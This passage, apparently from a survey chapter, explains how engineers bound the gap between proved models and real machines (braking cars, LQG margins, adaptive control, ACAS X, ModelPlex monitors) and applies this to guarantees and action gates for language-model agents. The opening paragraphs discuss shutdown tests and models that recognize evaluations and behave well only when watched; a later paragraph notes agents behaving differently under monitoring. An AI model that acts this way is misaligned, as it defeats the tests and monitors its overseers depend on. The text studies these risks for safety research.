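The shutdown prompts in Cullen and colleagues' tests are a paragraph long and offer two or four options. A deployed agent may work for hours, use tools, and encounter a shutdown request that isn't presented as a choice. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory, the record of an agent's run, into a shutdown evaluation, so testers could use much more realistic situations. They would still have to repeat the tests after further training or a change of tools, because either can change how the agent behaves.

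A greater difficulty is that a capable model may recognize a test. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with harmful goals would behave well as long as it expected people to penalize bad behaviour, and might stop once it detected that training was over. If such a model recognized every test, it would pass them all, and the results could not distinguish it from a well-behaved model. If it recognized only some tests, the others would still be informative, but the testers might not know which those were.

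The method of Højmark and colleagues reduces this problem because the conflict between grader and user comes from beliefs the model acquired in extra training before the test, so the test prompt can look like ordinary work. They suggest using it for other dispositions that are hard to measure in models that recognize tests. But the method works only if the model really accepts the new beliefs, and the extra training makes it slightly different from the model developers intend to deploy. Applying the result to the deployed model assumes that the extra training changed the tested model's beliefs but not its goals, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

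## How control engineers bound the difference between model and machine

Engineers who design brakes and autopilots also prove theorems about models and then rely on machines that differ from those models. They work on *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls a physical process. Several of their proofs turned out to depend on details that no real machine matches, so they began measuring the difference between model and machine and including it in the theorem.

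### What a proof about a braking car covers

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and its software brakes when the remaining distance falls to $v^2/(2b)$, exactly the distance the car needs to stop at deceleration $b$. At 20 m/s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², that distance is about 33 m. It is easy to prove that this car never hits an obstacle it detects in time.

On a wet road, the brakes may slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 m to stop but still starts braking 33 m from the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s (42 km/h) even though the theorem is true.

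*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes safety proofs about models that combine software steps, such as starting to brake, with differential equations for the motion between those steps. Such a proof covers infinitely many speeds, distances and moments at which the software could act, but it doesn't show that the equations are the right ones for the machine.

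Attempting a proof does uncover some missing assumptions. Platzer gives the example of a claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The claim is false as first written, because it doesn't rule out throwing the ball upwards. A modeller can prove it only after adding conditions such as a starting speed of zero. But a theorem prover will accept a deceleration of 6 m/s², because the theorem about a car with that deceleration is valid.

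The modeller can instead prove the theorem for a range of decelerations. If the range starts at 4 m/s², the software has to brake at 50 m, which is 17 m earlier than a dry road requires. Including ice, at perhaps 1 m/s², would mean braking at 200 m, which few people would want in a car. Someone has to decide from measurements which roads to include. Platzer recommends also using a range for the behaviour of other drivers, because it is hard to know exactly what the car in front will do.

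### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Model error is harder to deal with when the controller uses feedback. The controller measures the machine's behavior, acts, and measures again, so the effect of an error comes back in the next measurement. A feedback loop is *unstable* if small deviations grow instead of dying away. Its *stability margins* describe how much model error it can tolerate before that happens. The gain margin is the factor by which the size of the machine's response can differ from the model's, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the response can have.

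A standard method from the 1960s finds the controller that minimizes a sum of the squares of the machine's deviations and of the control effort. The *state* of a machine is the set of quantities that determine its future behaviour, such as position and speed. If the controller can measure the whole state, its optimality guarantees large stability margins. The loop stays stable if the machine responds anywhere from just over half as strongly as the model predicts to many times as strongly, and the loop's phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

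Sensors usually measure only part of the state, so the controller has to estimate the rest. For linear equations and Gaussian noise, engineers also know the best estimator, and combining it with the optimal controller gives the best overall design. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

Doyle proved this with a machine that has two state variables, only one of them measured. Let $m$ be the ratio between the machine's actual response and the modelled one, so $m=1$ if the model is exact. The loop can be stable only if

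$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df},\qquad f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\quad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Here $q$ sets how heavily the cost function penalizes deviations, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the random disturbances. If both are 60, then $d$ and $f$ are both 10, and $m$ must be between 0.92 and 1.01 for stability. A motor 2% stronger than its specification would make the optimal controller unstable. Even with the most favourable values of $q$ and $\sigma$, the motor can be only about 6% stronger than specified.

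The example is somewhat unusual because a single disturbance pushes on both state variables at once. If the disturbance acts only where the control does, a designer can recover nearly the full margins by designing the estimator as if the disturbance were far stronger than it is. The controller is then no longer optimal according to the model, but it tolerates errors in the model much better. Doyle's result is a warning for anyone extending a theorem about a fully informed optimal agent to one that has to estimate its situation, because the second agent is still optimal but may not have the first's tolerance for error.

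### A stability proof that a small lag defeated

An *adaptive* controller changes its own settings during operation, so it is more like a learning system than a fixed controller is. By 1980, theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues found that the proofs shared the restrictive assumption that the designer knows the machine's *relative degree*. This is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control signal and the output.

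In their simulations, the controller's designer believes that the machine has one stage. In engineers' notation, where $s$ stands for taking the rate of change, the believed machine is $2/(s+1)$. The simulated machine is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

For slow signals, the second factor is close to 1 and adds a lag of about 0.13 seconds, while the main part takes about a second to respond. Most engineers would leave the second factor out of the model. The controller multiplies the command by one setting and the measured output by another, and it adjusts both settings to make the machine behave like the target $3/(s+3)$. It changes each setting in proportion to the current error times the signal that the setting multiplies.

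Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant command of 2 and added a disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$ to the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but the feedback setting kept drifting until the system became unstable. The setting drifts because the adjustment rule multiplies the error by the measured output. The disturbance is in both, so the product contains the disturbance squared, which doesn't average out to zero, and the rule keeps strengthening the feedback.

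In the designer's model, raising the feedback gain never makes the loop unstable. With the extra lag, the loop becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 17, according to a standard test for cubic equations. The gain started at 0.65, and the adjustment rule puts no upper limit on it.

A disturbance of $0.5\sin 16.1t$ caused instability in a different way. At that frequency, the machine's total lag turns each correction into a push in the wrong direction. Even a constant disturbance of 3, with the command at zero, eventually caused instability. Rohrs and colleagues report that the time until failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so reducing that remaining disturbance to a tenth makes failure take 100 times as long. A tester who watched the output for a limited time could easily have approved this controller.

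Their conclusion that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence was too sweeping. They reasoned that every machine has some dynamics that the model omits, and that no machine is free of disturbances such as mains hum. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and includes it among the failures that now have explanations and remedies. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one setting, so two settings can drift together while the output still looks right. Varied commands, at frequencies where the model is accurate, determine both settings. Engineers can also switch off adaptation when the data are uninformative.

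The earlier stability theory was still flawed, because small neglected lags can destroy the property it relied on, as Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) pointed out. Getting useful margins for adaptive systems took much longer than finding the flaw. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, a later thesis, describes this as a long-standing open problem and solves it for one class of linear machines whose full state the controller can measure.

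### Proving a property for every machine near the model

In *robust control*, engineers state how far the real machine may be from the model and prove the property for every machine within that distance. The braking theorem for all decelerations of at least 4 m/s² is a simple case. For feedback loops, the basic tool is the *small-gain condition*.

To use it, an engineer treats the real machine as the model plus an error part. A signal leaves the error part, passes through the rest of the loop and returns to the error part. If each round trip makes the signal smaller, it dies away, and the error can't destabilize the loop. Let $D(\omega)$ be the size of the error relative to the model's response at frequency $\omega$, and let $G(\omega)$ be the factor by which the rest of the loop scales the signal. If the error part and the modelled loop are each stable on their own, it is enough that

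$$G(\omega)\,D(\omega)<1\quad\text{at every frequency }\omega.$$

We can apply this to the machine that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, with a fixed feedback gain $K$ instead of an adaptive one. The factor for the rest of the loop is then $G(\omega)=2K/\sqrt{\omega^2+(1+2K)^2}$. The relative error $D$ is close to zero for slow signals but peaks at about 1.16, so at some frequencies the model is more than 100% wrong. At the starting gain of 0.65, $G\times D$ still never exceeds 0.14, because the feedback is weak at the frequencies where the model is inaccurate. Each round trip leaves at most 14% of the signal, and all the trips together add up to at most $1/(1-0.14)$, or about 1.16 times the original signal, so the loop is safe.

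The condition holds for gains up to about 17, which is almost exactly where the real loop becomes unstable. It is often stricter than necessary, because it uses only the size of the error and so has to cover the worst machine with an error of that size.

This guarantee holds for as long as the machine runs. The bound $T\times d$ for an agent acting in steps grows with the number of steps because it covers the case where every small error has lasting consequences, whereas in a stable loop the consequences fade. The guarantee limits performance, since a larger $D$ requires weaker feedback and slower corrections. The engineer also has to know $D$, but not what causes the error. Engineers typically find $D$ by driving the machine at many frequencies and comparing its response with the model's.

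### Measuring how close two systems are

Many industrial systems are too complicated for a frequency-by-frequency comparison, so *conformance* testing compares the outputs of the model and the system directly. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) run a model and an implementation from the same starting conditions with the same inputs. They count the two outputs as close, with tolerances $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$, if for every moment in either recording there is a moment in the other, less than $\tau$ away in time, at which the values differ by less than $\varepsilon$.

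The tolerance in time is useful because computers and machines rarely switch at exactly the same instant. A brake signal that comes on a tenth of a second late differs completely from the model's signal during that tenth, but the two count as close if $\tau$ is slightly larger than 0.1 seconds. The car's position needs a separate comparison, because at 20 m/s this delay moves the stopping point by 2 m.

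A property proved for a model carries over to the real system if the model satisfies it with more margin than the distance between the two. If a modelled car always stays at least 3 m from an obstacle, and the real car is always within 2 m of some position of the modelled car, then the real car always stays at least 1 m from the obstacle. A property with a deadline also needs a margin in time. If the modelled car stops only 0.1 seconds before the deadline, a timing difference of 0.2 seconds can make the real car miss it.

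Abbas and colleagues estimate the largest distance with an optimization program that searches for inputs on which the systems disagree. They once compared a simple model of an automatic transmission with a much more detailed engine simulation that had 56 state variables and many components they could not inspect. With $\tau$ at half a millisecond, they estimated the smallest adequate $\varepsilon$ at about 4.88 over runs of 104 seconds. The outputs were engine speed in revolutions per minute and vehicle speed in miles per hour, and a difference of 4.88 matters far more for vehicle speed than for engine speed.

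A search can find a disagreement but can't rule one out, so the guarantees are only probabilistic. In another experiment, the team made fifteen altered versions of a navigation benchmark and tested whether each would return to the same operating mode as the original within half a second of any disagreement. They ran twenty searches of up to 500 tests on each version and found violations in twelve of the fifteen. For three of the twelve, a single test was enough. But for one version, seven of the twenty searches found nothing, so a team that ran only one search could have wrongly concluded that the version conformed.

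Abbas and colleagues also give a reason to measure conformance instead of just testing the safety property on the real system. Much of what people expect from a complex system is never written down. If the real system stays close to a model that engineers have studied thoroughly, its unspecified behaviour is likely to be familiar too. Muzy (2026) argues in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this link between verified models and running systems is still underdeveloped, because formal verification leaves out physical limits on execution such as delays and energy supply.

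### An aircraft system with a human in the proof

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, to succeed the current system, TCAS. ACAS X advises the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed, for instance by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Its advice comes mainly from a large table of scores. The designers computed the table with an optimization program that penalizes near-collisions heavily and unnecessary alerts slightly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues set out to determine when that advice is safe.

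The team first worked out a *safe region* for each kind of advice, which is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice cannot bring the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other (a near-collision). A theorem prover checked that the regions are correct. The team then looked up the table's advice at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points and used simple arithmetic to test whether the point lay in the safe region for that advice. They did not try to prove anything about the optimization.

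In the proof's model, the pilot starts to comply within five seconds, accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more, and follows the advice until new advice arrives. When ACAS X strengthens earlier advice, the model assumes that the pilot responds within three seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity. Before complying, the pilot may climb or descend with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity. The theorem covers every way of flying within these limits and assumes nothing about what the pilot believes or wants.

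With a three-second delay, the comparison produced about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the grid points, where the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advice was. The remaining 97.7% included situations where no available advice could guarantee safety, so they were not all safe.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending just as fast. If both had continued, they would have passed with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. But the table advised the pilot not to climb, and levelling off put the two aircraft on a collision course, with a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the ACAS X developers then began to improve.

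Many other counterexamples were false alarms, because the proof required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice every second. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for one later correction and were left with between 31.6 million and 898.7 million counterexamples, a 28-fold range that depended on the pilot model. Both extremes assume the same slow reactions, with five seconds before the pilot responds to the first advice. They differ only in how sharply the pilot may climb or descend before complying and how far the pilot may overshoot the advised acceleration.

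Recorded radar data show that real pilots vary considerably in how quickly and strongly they respond, and some don't follow the advice at all. The 2002 collision over Überlingen occurred after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice, and the model doesn't cover a pilot who obeys the controller in such a conflict.

The proof also assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and that ACAS X receives exact positions and speeds. More recent proofs treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft may change course. The 2016 paper describes its check of the table as a thorough test, not a verification, because it didn't cover the advice that the system calculates between grid points. The check also left out separate rules that adjust the table's advice near the ground or when both aircraft have the system.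 Even so, the work found faults in a safety-critical system before it entered service.

### What a learned agent lacks

The engineers in these cases could express the difference between model and machine as a quantity, such as metres of position or percent of response. A useful distance is much harder to define for an agent that acts through text. Of two computer commands that differ by one character, one may list the files in a folder while the other deletes them. A difference in probabilities, as in the bound $T\times d$, avoids this problem, but testers would have to measure very small probabilities over long histories.

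Researchers can measure how closely a learned agent satisfies an assumption, but they can't yet turn that measurement into a guarantee. Cullen and colleagues, for example, scored their language models' neutrality by how evenly the models chose between run lengths. No theorem converts a score of 0.8 into a limit on how often a model will accept worse work to influence its shutdown, so the rule about carrying over properties can't be applied.

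Physical machines also follow stable laws with few parameters. Someone who has measured a car's braking at 10 and 20 m/s can predict its stopping distance at 30 m/s fairly well. A language model has billions of parameters, and no comparable formula predicts its behaviour on a new kind of task from its behaviour on two familiar ones. Checking every possible input to a language model is also infeasible. Seven quantities describe a situation in the ACAS X table, and a cluster of 480 processor cores took about eight days to check all 648 billion combinations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has over a thousand times that many possible inputs of just three pieces.

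A learned agent's surroundings also adapt to it, unlike a wet road, which doesn't become more slippery because a car relies on it. For example, users search for wordings that get around the agent's restrictions.

Engineers can also usually rely on old measurements for a while. Brakes, for example, wear gradually, and a mechanic can inspect them before they become dangerous. For a language-model agent, a measured distance applies only to one version and one set-up, and developers often replace both within months.

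### Where the comparison is fairer than it looks

Control engineers' success depends on more than exact physical laws. The small-gain condition lets them leave part of the machine unexplained, as long as they can bound the size of its effect. Conformance testing works on components that nobody can look inside. ACAS X was hard to verify by the standards of its time, because an optimization program had generated its table and nobody had designed it with verification in mind.

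A robust guarantee can hold even when the surroundings adapt, because it covers every error within the stated limit, including one that an intelligent opponent chooses. With a language-model agent, the difficulty is finding a limit that an opponent can't exceed. Developers can sometimes impose one through the agent's permissions, for example by capping the money it can spend or the number of files it can change.

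A neural network is in one respect easier to study than a car, because its parameters don't wear out and a developer can keep a version unchanged for as long as necessary. Testers can also make thousands of copies, start them all from the same situation, and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a human pilot.

The pilot model in the ACAS X proof may be the most useful precedent. Pilots are intelligent, have goals of their own, and follow no known equation. The proof assumes only limits on what they do, and radar records can show how often real pilots stay within such limits. A theorem about a learned agent could likewise assume that the agent stops issuing commands within five seconds of a stop signal, without assuming that it has a utility function or correct beliefs. Records of real use could show how often that holds. These records would be weaker evidence than the radar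 data if the agent behaved differently when it detected monitoring. A stop signal in a real emergency might also come in circumstances the records don't cover.

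## Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers usually measure the difference between model and machine before the machine enters service, but that difference can change afterwards, for example when a car tested on a dry track is driven on a wet road. A *run-time monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the system still matches the model used in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive such a monitor from the safety proof, so that engineers know exactly what a passed check implies.

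### From a proof to a monitor

The method applies to the car approaching a stationary obstacle. The car's designers say its brakes slow it at 6 m/s². Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle in metres and $v$ the speed in metres per second. At least every 0.1 seconds, the software decides whether to hold the car's speed or brake. It may hold the speed only if the car could do so for another 0.1 seconds and still stop before the obstacle, which requires $d \ge v^2/12 + 0.1v$. At 20 m/s, the minimum distance is 35.3 m.

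The first step is to prove this model safe. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every cycle. Here it is $d \ge v^2/12$, which means the car has room to stop. Holding the speed for one cycle uses at most $0.1v$ metres, a margin the software's rule already includes. Braking for a time $t$ reduces both sides of the inequality by the same amount, $vt-3t^2$. The invariant therefore always holds, and the car never reaches the obstacle while still moving.

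The second step is to turn the model into a question about two successive measurements: could the model have produced this change? If a plus sign marks the newer values and $t$ is the time between the measurements, a braking cycle fits the model when

$$0\le t\le 0.1,\qquad v^+=v-6t,\qquad d^+=d-vt+3t^2.$$

A cycle at constant speed has a similar formula, which includes the software's rule for holding speed. In ModelPlex, a theorem prover derives these formulas by applying logical rules that replace loops and differential equations with ordinary arithmetic. It drops whatever it can prove in advance and keeps the conditions that depend on measurements. Writing these formulas by hand is error-prone. In Mitsch and Platzer's water tank example, the water level must not be negative at the start or the end of a cycle, and a programmer could easily forget to check one of them.

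The third step is to evaluate the formulas in every cycle, which takes little time because the work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the brakes or the engine. A *model monitor* uses the next measurements to check whether the car moved as the model predicted. If either check fails, the fourth step is to switch to a *fallback*, a simple action that the proof covers, such as full braking.

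The derived formulas compare each step with the model, so a monitor that checks them can raise the alarm while the car is still safe. Mitsch and Platzer explain that two more obvious monitors would raise it too late. One that checked the safety property, $d>0$, would raise it during the collision, and one that checked only the invariant would raise it once the car no longer had room to stop.

### What the theorem guarantees

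Suppose the model has been proved safe, the system started in a state the proof allows, and every pair of successive measurements so far has passed the model monitor. The theorem then guarantees that the system is safe at the latest measurement. Each passed check shows that the model could have taken the same step. Together, the steps form a complete run of the model, and the safety proof covers every such run.

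This guarantee covers the past and present. For the next cycle, a second theorem shows that a command approved by the controller monitor preserves the invariant, so the car will still be safe after that cycle if it moves as the model predicts, which nobody can check in advance. The monitor also receives measurements only at certain moments, so a guarantee for the time between them requires a limit on how far the car's real motion can deviate from the model.

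On the wet road, the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s². Its speed should fall by 0.6 m/s over a 0.1-second cycle but falls by only 0.4 m/s, so the model monitor's check fails after the first cycle of braking. The fallback is full braking, which uses the same weak brakes. If the car began to brake 33.3 m from the obstacle, it is now 31.4 m away and travelling at 19.6 m/s. It needs another 48 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at the same speed as it would without a monitor.

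In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove separate theorems about recovering from a bad command and from a violation of the physical model. The fallback can replace a bad command before it has any effect, so the system stays safe as long as the physics fits the model. A violation of the physical model can be detected only through its effects. For this case, they prove that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted when the violation began. This doesn't guarantee safety for a car that is already too close to an obstacle when the violation is detected.

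To act earlier, the software needs a limit on the deviation. ModelPlex's third check, the *prediction monitor*, tests whether any deviation within that limit could make the system unsafe before the next cycle. If the designers know that the brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s², the check makes the car brake at 52 m instead of 35.3 m. The car would need the same margin if the designers had used a wider model from the start and proved the theorem for brakes this weak.

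*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem of this wider kind for robots whose brakes may deliver only a known fraction of the commanded force. One example is a robot moving at 1 m/s among stationary obstacles, with braking and acceleration of 1 m/s² and a control cycle of 0.05 seconds. The paper's formula requires it to be about 0.6 m from an obstacle if its brakes are perfect, and 1.15 m if they may work at half strength.

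A fallback that doesn't depend on the brakes, such as steering onto an empty hard shoulder, could sometimes save the car. It would need its own proof and would have to rely on something other than what has failed, but on a wet road steering depends on the same tyres as braking.

### Tolerances and slow drift

A monitor that requires an exact match with the model would raise the alarm constantly. In Platzer's example, a bouncing ball is modelled without energy loss, so any real ball sets off the monitor because it loses height with each bounce. That alarm usefully shows that an assumption is wrong, but small errors in sensors and motors also cause alarms in systems whose models are good enough. Designers therefore build tolerances into the model and repeat the proof.

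A check that allows for sensor error can miss a gradual change. Suppose a proof assumes that another aircraft flies at a constant speed, and a sensor measures that speed to within 0.1 units. Two readings can then differ by up to 0.2 even if the speed is constant, so the check has to allow that difference between successive readings. Readings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would all pass, and after ten more such steps the reading could rise by another 2 units without an alarm.

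Mitsch and Platzer solve this by keeping a running estimate of the values consistent with every reading so far. The first reading allows speeds from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second allows 0.6 to 0.8, so the only constant speed that fits both is 0.6. The third reading allows 0.8 to 1.0, which excludes 0.6, so the monitor raises the alarm. The theorem still assumes that the sensor never errs by more than 0.1, and the monitor would not detect a broken sensor that keeps reporting a plausible speed.

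### Simplex and the ground robots

Seto and colleagues described this arrangement of a complex controller, a check and a simple fallback in 1998, before ModelPlex. They called it the *Simplex* architecture and designed it for upgrading control software safely. The complex controller does the normal work and needs no verification. A trusted rule checks whether each of its commands is known to be safe. If one isn't, a simple verified controller takes over until the system is well within safe limits again.

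In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that only the rule and the fallback are critical to safety in this design, so engineers can replace the complex controller without repeating the proof. According to Platzer, ModelPlex extends Simplex by deriving the rule from a verified model, with a proof that the rule is correct, and by checking the physics as well as the commands.

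In an earlier study, *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a laser sensor accurate to within 3 cm. The model lets the robot drive only if it is at least as far from the obstacle as it could travel in one cycle, which is 5.5 cm for a cycle of up to 0.22 seconds. They started the robot 75 cm from an obstacle and gave it a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to full speed close to the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, and the fallback engaged about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 cm from it.

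The method can correct a bad command like that. In simulations, the team also tried large disturbances and obstacles that moved towards the robot, both of which violate the physical model. The monitor detected these violations, but the theorem no longer applied. The paper is inconsistent about what happened next. According to its text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but a figure caption mentions a collision caused by the environment. In the generated software, a violation of this kind ends the verified control loop and hands over to unverified recovery code.

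The 2019 study used a more realistic simulated car that had to follow a planned path to within 1 m and obey speed limits at each waypoint. The team proved that the modelled car obeys the limits and can always reach the next waypoint, which rules out a model that is safe only because it never moves. The proof doesn't cover collisions directly, but relies on a planner to choose waypoints that keep the car clear of obstacles.

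No safety violation occurred in any of the simulated drives. The check on commands failed between 0.1% and 4.7% of the time. The check on the physics failed much more often, between about 4% and 66% of the time, because the simulator's physics was more complicated than the model's. All three versions of the better automatic controller reached the 66% rate on a fast track with wide curves.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, but on the fast track they applied only about a third of the time. The absence of violations there is therefore mostly a test result rather than a consequence of the theorem. The failure rate is still useful because it measures how often the proof applies, which cannot be learned from a safety theorem without a monitor.

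### A learned controller behind the check

Since the complex controller needs no proof, it can be a neural network. Platzer describes several ways to combine a network with a monitor. The simplest is to train the network as usual and add the monitor at deployment. The network may then perform worse, because the monitor overrules some of its actions, which didn't happen during training.

Another way is to keep the monitor in place during training. The network learns which actions the monitor will reject, and it gets that signal immediately rather than having to link an accident to a much earlier decision. In experiments, this made learning considerably faster. But the network may come to depend on the monitor and behave badly if someone later removes it.

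A third method helps when the designers are unsure which of several models is right. The system takes only actions that are safe under every plausible model, and it discards a model once its predictions fail. For the braking car, the models might describe dry, wet and icy roads. The car would start cautiously and drive faster after a few gentle brake tests had ruled out ice. The guarantee holds only if one of the models is right, or can at least be corrected. This is the realizability assumption from theories of ideal agents, applied to a list of hypotheses short enough for an engineer to read.

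In all of these designs, the theorem is about the check and the fallback. It holds whatever the network's goals or beliefs are, and whether or not the network is an optimizer. This removes most of the assumptions that make theorems about idealized agents hard to apply. The theorem still depends on the model of the surroundings being right and on every action passing through the check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

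*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

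Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to handle refunds. The specification is that the agent pays out at most £500 a day. In the world model, money leaves the account only through the refund tool, and a refund of £40 reduces the balance by £40. A small program, the gate, adds up the day's refunds and blocks any that would take the total above £500. The proof that the total stays within the limit is a few lines long, and it holds whatever the network outputs and however a customer words a request.

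Software agents have an advantage over cars because many of their actions are commands that a gate can stop before they take effect. But an error in the world model is as hard for them to recover from as it is for the car. If the model omits a £2 fee that the bank charges for each refund, a monitor that compares balances will detect the error only after the bank has taken the first £2. Refusing to act is also not always a safe fallback. If a gate stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database, some records may be left in neither the old system nor the new one.

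Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about a system of symbols, not the physical world. He adds that the most serious threats from AI involve processes too complex to model rigorously, and that precise enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to collect. A machine that makes DNA to order is a good test of the objection. Proving that it never makes a dangerous virus would require a model that predicts from a DNA sequence what the resulting organism does in a human body, and nobody has such a model.

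Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to the world model. They propose that the model should represent its own uncertainty, so that the proof covers a range of possible worlds. Engineers do this when they prove a braking theorem for every deceleration above 4 m/s². It works well if the range is narrow. But for an unfamiliar DNA sequence, a range that reflected the actual uncertainty would run from harmless to lethal, and the verifier would have to reject nearly everything.

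Another answer is to build systems that are easy to prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that powerful AI could search for the proofs while simple programs check them, and that hardware could be built to run only programs that come with a proof. The DNA machine, for example, could be restricted to sequences on an approved list. Proving that it stays within the list requires no model of the human body. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and researchers could not use the machine to make new sequences.

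Dickson's objection is strongest against broad claims, such as a proof that an AI system will never contribute to a pandemic. It is much weaker against the refund limit, because the relevant part of the world is a bank account with a published interface.

Safeguarded AI, the British research programme on mathematical guarantees, started from the same three components. It planned to apply them to particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, for which experts can write and inspect a world model. Focusing on one use at a time suits the method because an engineer can list the variables that matter to a grid more easily than those that matter to a general-purpose assistant. The programme revised its plans in November 2025 and again in May 2026.

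### Rules for language-model agents

A gate for a language-model agent can enforce a rule exactly if the rule depends only on things that a program can read from the action and its own records, such as the amount of a refund, the recipient's account number, the folder a file is in or the number of messages sent that day. It cannot exactly enforce a rule such as "refund only customers whose goods were faulty", because somebody has to interpret what the customer wrote. Rules against misleading people or revealing confidential information in different words also require interpretation.

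One response is to add a classifier that labels each proposed action with its effects, such as "deletes data" or "reveals a secret", and a gate that blocks every action with a forbidden label. If the classifier never misses a forbidden effect, the agent never causes one. This theorem holds for any agent and any list of forbidden effects, but developers still have to solve the entire safety problem when they build the classifier.

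A theorem of this kind can still be useful, because developers can learn from it what to build and which errors matter. The guarantee still holds if the classifier wrongly blocks harmless actions, but the classifier must not miss harmful ones. As with the learned utilities in Nayebi's theorem, a low average error rate on a test set isn't enough.

Developers can avoid needing a perfect classifier by blocking every action they haven't specifically approved. The refund agent could have three tools: one to look up an order, one to issue a refund of up to £50, and one to pass the case to a person. The effects of each tool are then simple enough to describe by hand. This makes the agent less useful, because it has to pass any case its designers didn't foresee to a person.

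### What undecidability results rule out

Such guarantees are compatible with Franco and Gershenson's result that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program, as the standard argument for such results shows.

Suppose a perfect predictor existed. For any ordinary program $P$, we could build an agent that first runs $P$ in isolation and then, if $P$ finishes, runs the dangerous program. The agent is dangerous exactly when $P$ finishes, so the predictor could determine whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

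The argument applies to a predictor that always returns a correct answer for agents that can run any program. It doesn't rule out a verifier that returns "safe" for some agents and "unknown" for the rest. It doesn't affect the refund gate either, because the gate makes no prediction about the agent and only compares a total with 500 when a refund request arrives.

Limiting an agent's memory makes its behaviour predictable in principle. An agent with 20 bits of memory in a fixed environment has about a million possible states, and a computer can check them all in moments. With 300 bits, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. No known general method avoids this growth, but particular agents may have a structure that makes a proof short. For the braking car, one inequality covers infinitely many speeds and distances.

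The results matter most when developers give an agent a general command line. A gate must then judge arbitrary programs before they run, and any gate will miss some dangerous programs or block some safe ones. Developers who want a guarantee have to let the gate block some safe programs, or run the programs on an isolated machine where the worst outcome is tolerable. With an isolated machine, the theorem would be about the isolation, and the agent could run any program inside it.

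A separate gate for each agent may not be enough when several agents share resources. Two refund agents that each stay within £500 a day can together take £1,000 a day from the same account. The proof for each agent remains correct, but the shop needs a limit on the account, enforced by one gate that both agents must use.

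## Finding errors between the proved statement and the running software

The proof about the refund gate covers only the arithmetic that keeps a day's refunds within £500. The shop's software also receives requests over a network, saves the total to a disk and sends approved refunds to a bank. If the connection fails just after a £40 refund goes out and the software resends the instruction, the bank may pay £40 twice while the gate counts it once. The shop can therefore still lose more than £500 in a day, even though the proof is correct and the gate adds correctly.

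A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't establish. It includes the specification, verifier, compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware. Nobody can test all of this thoroughly, so it helps to know which parts have failed in practice.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

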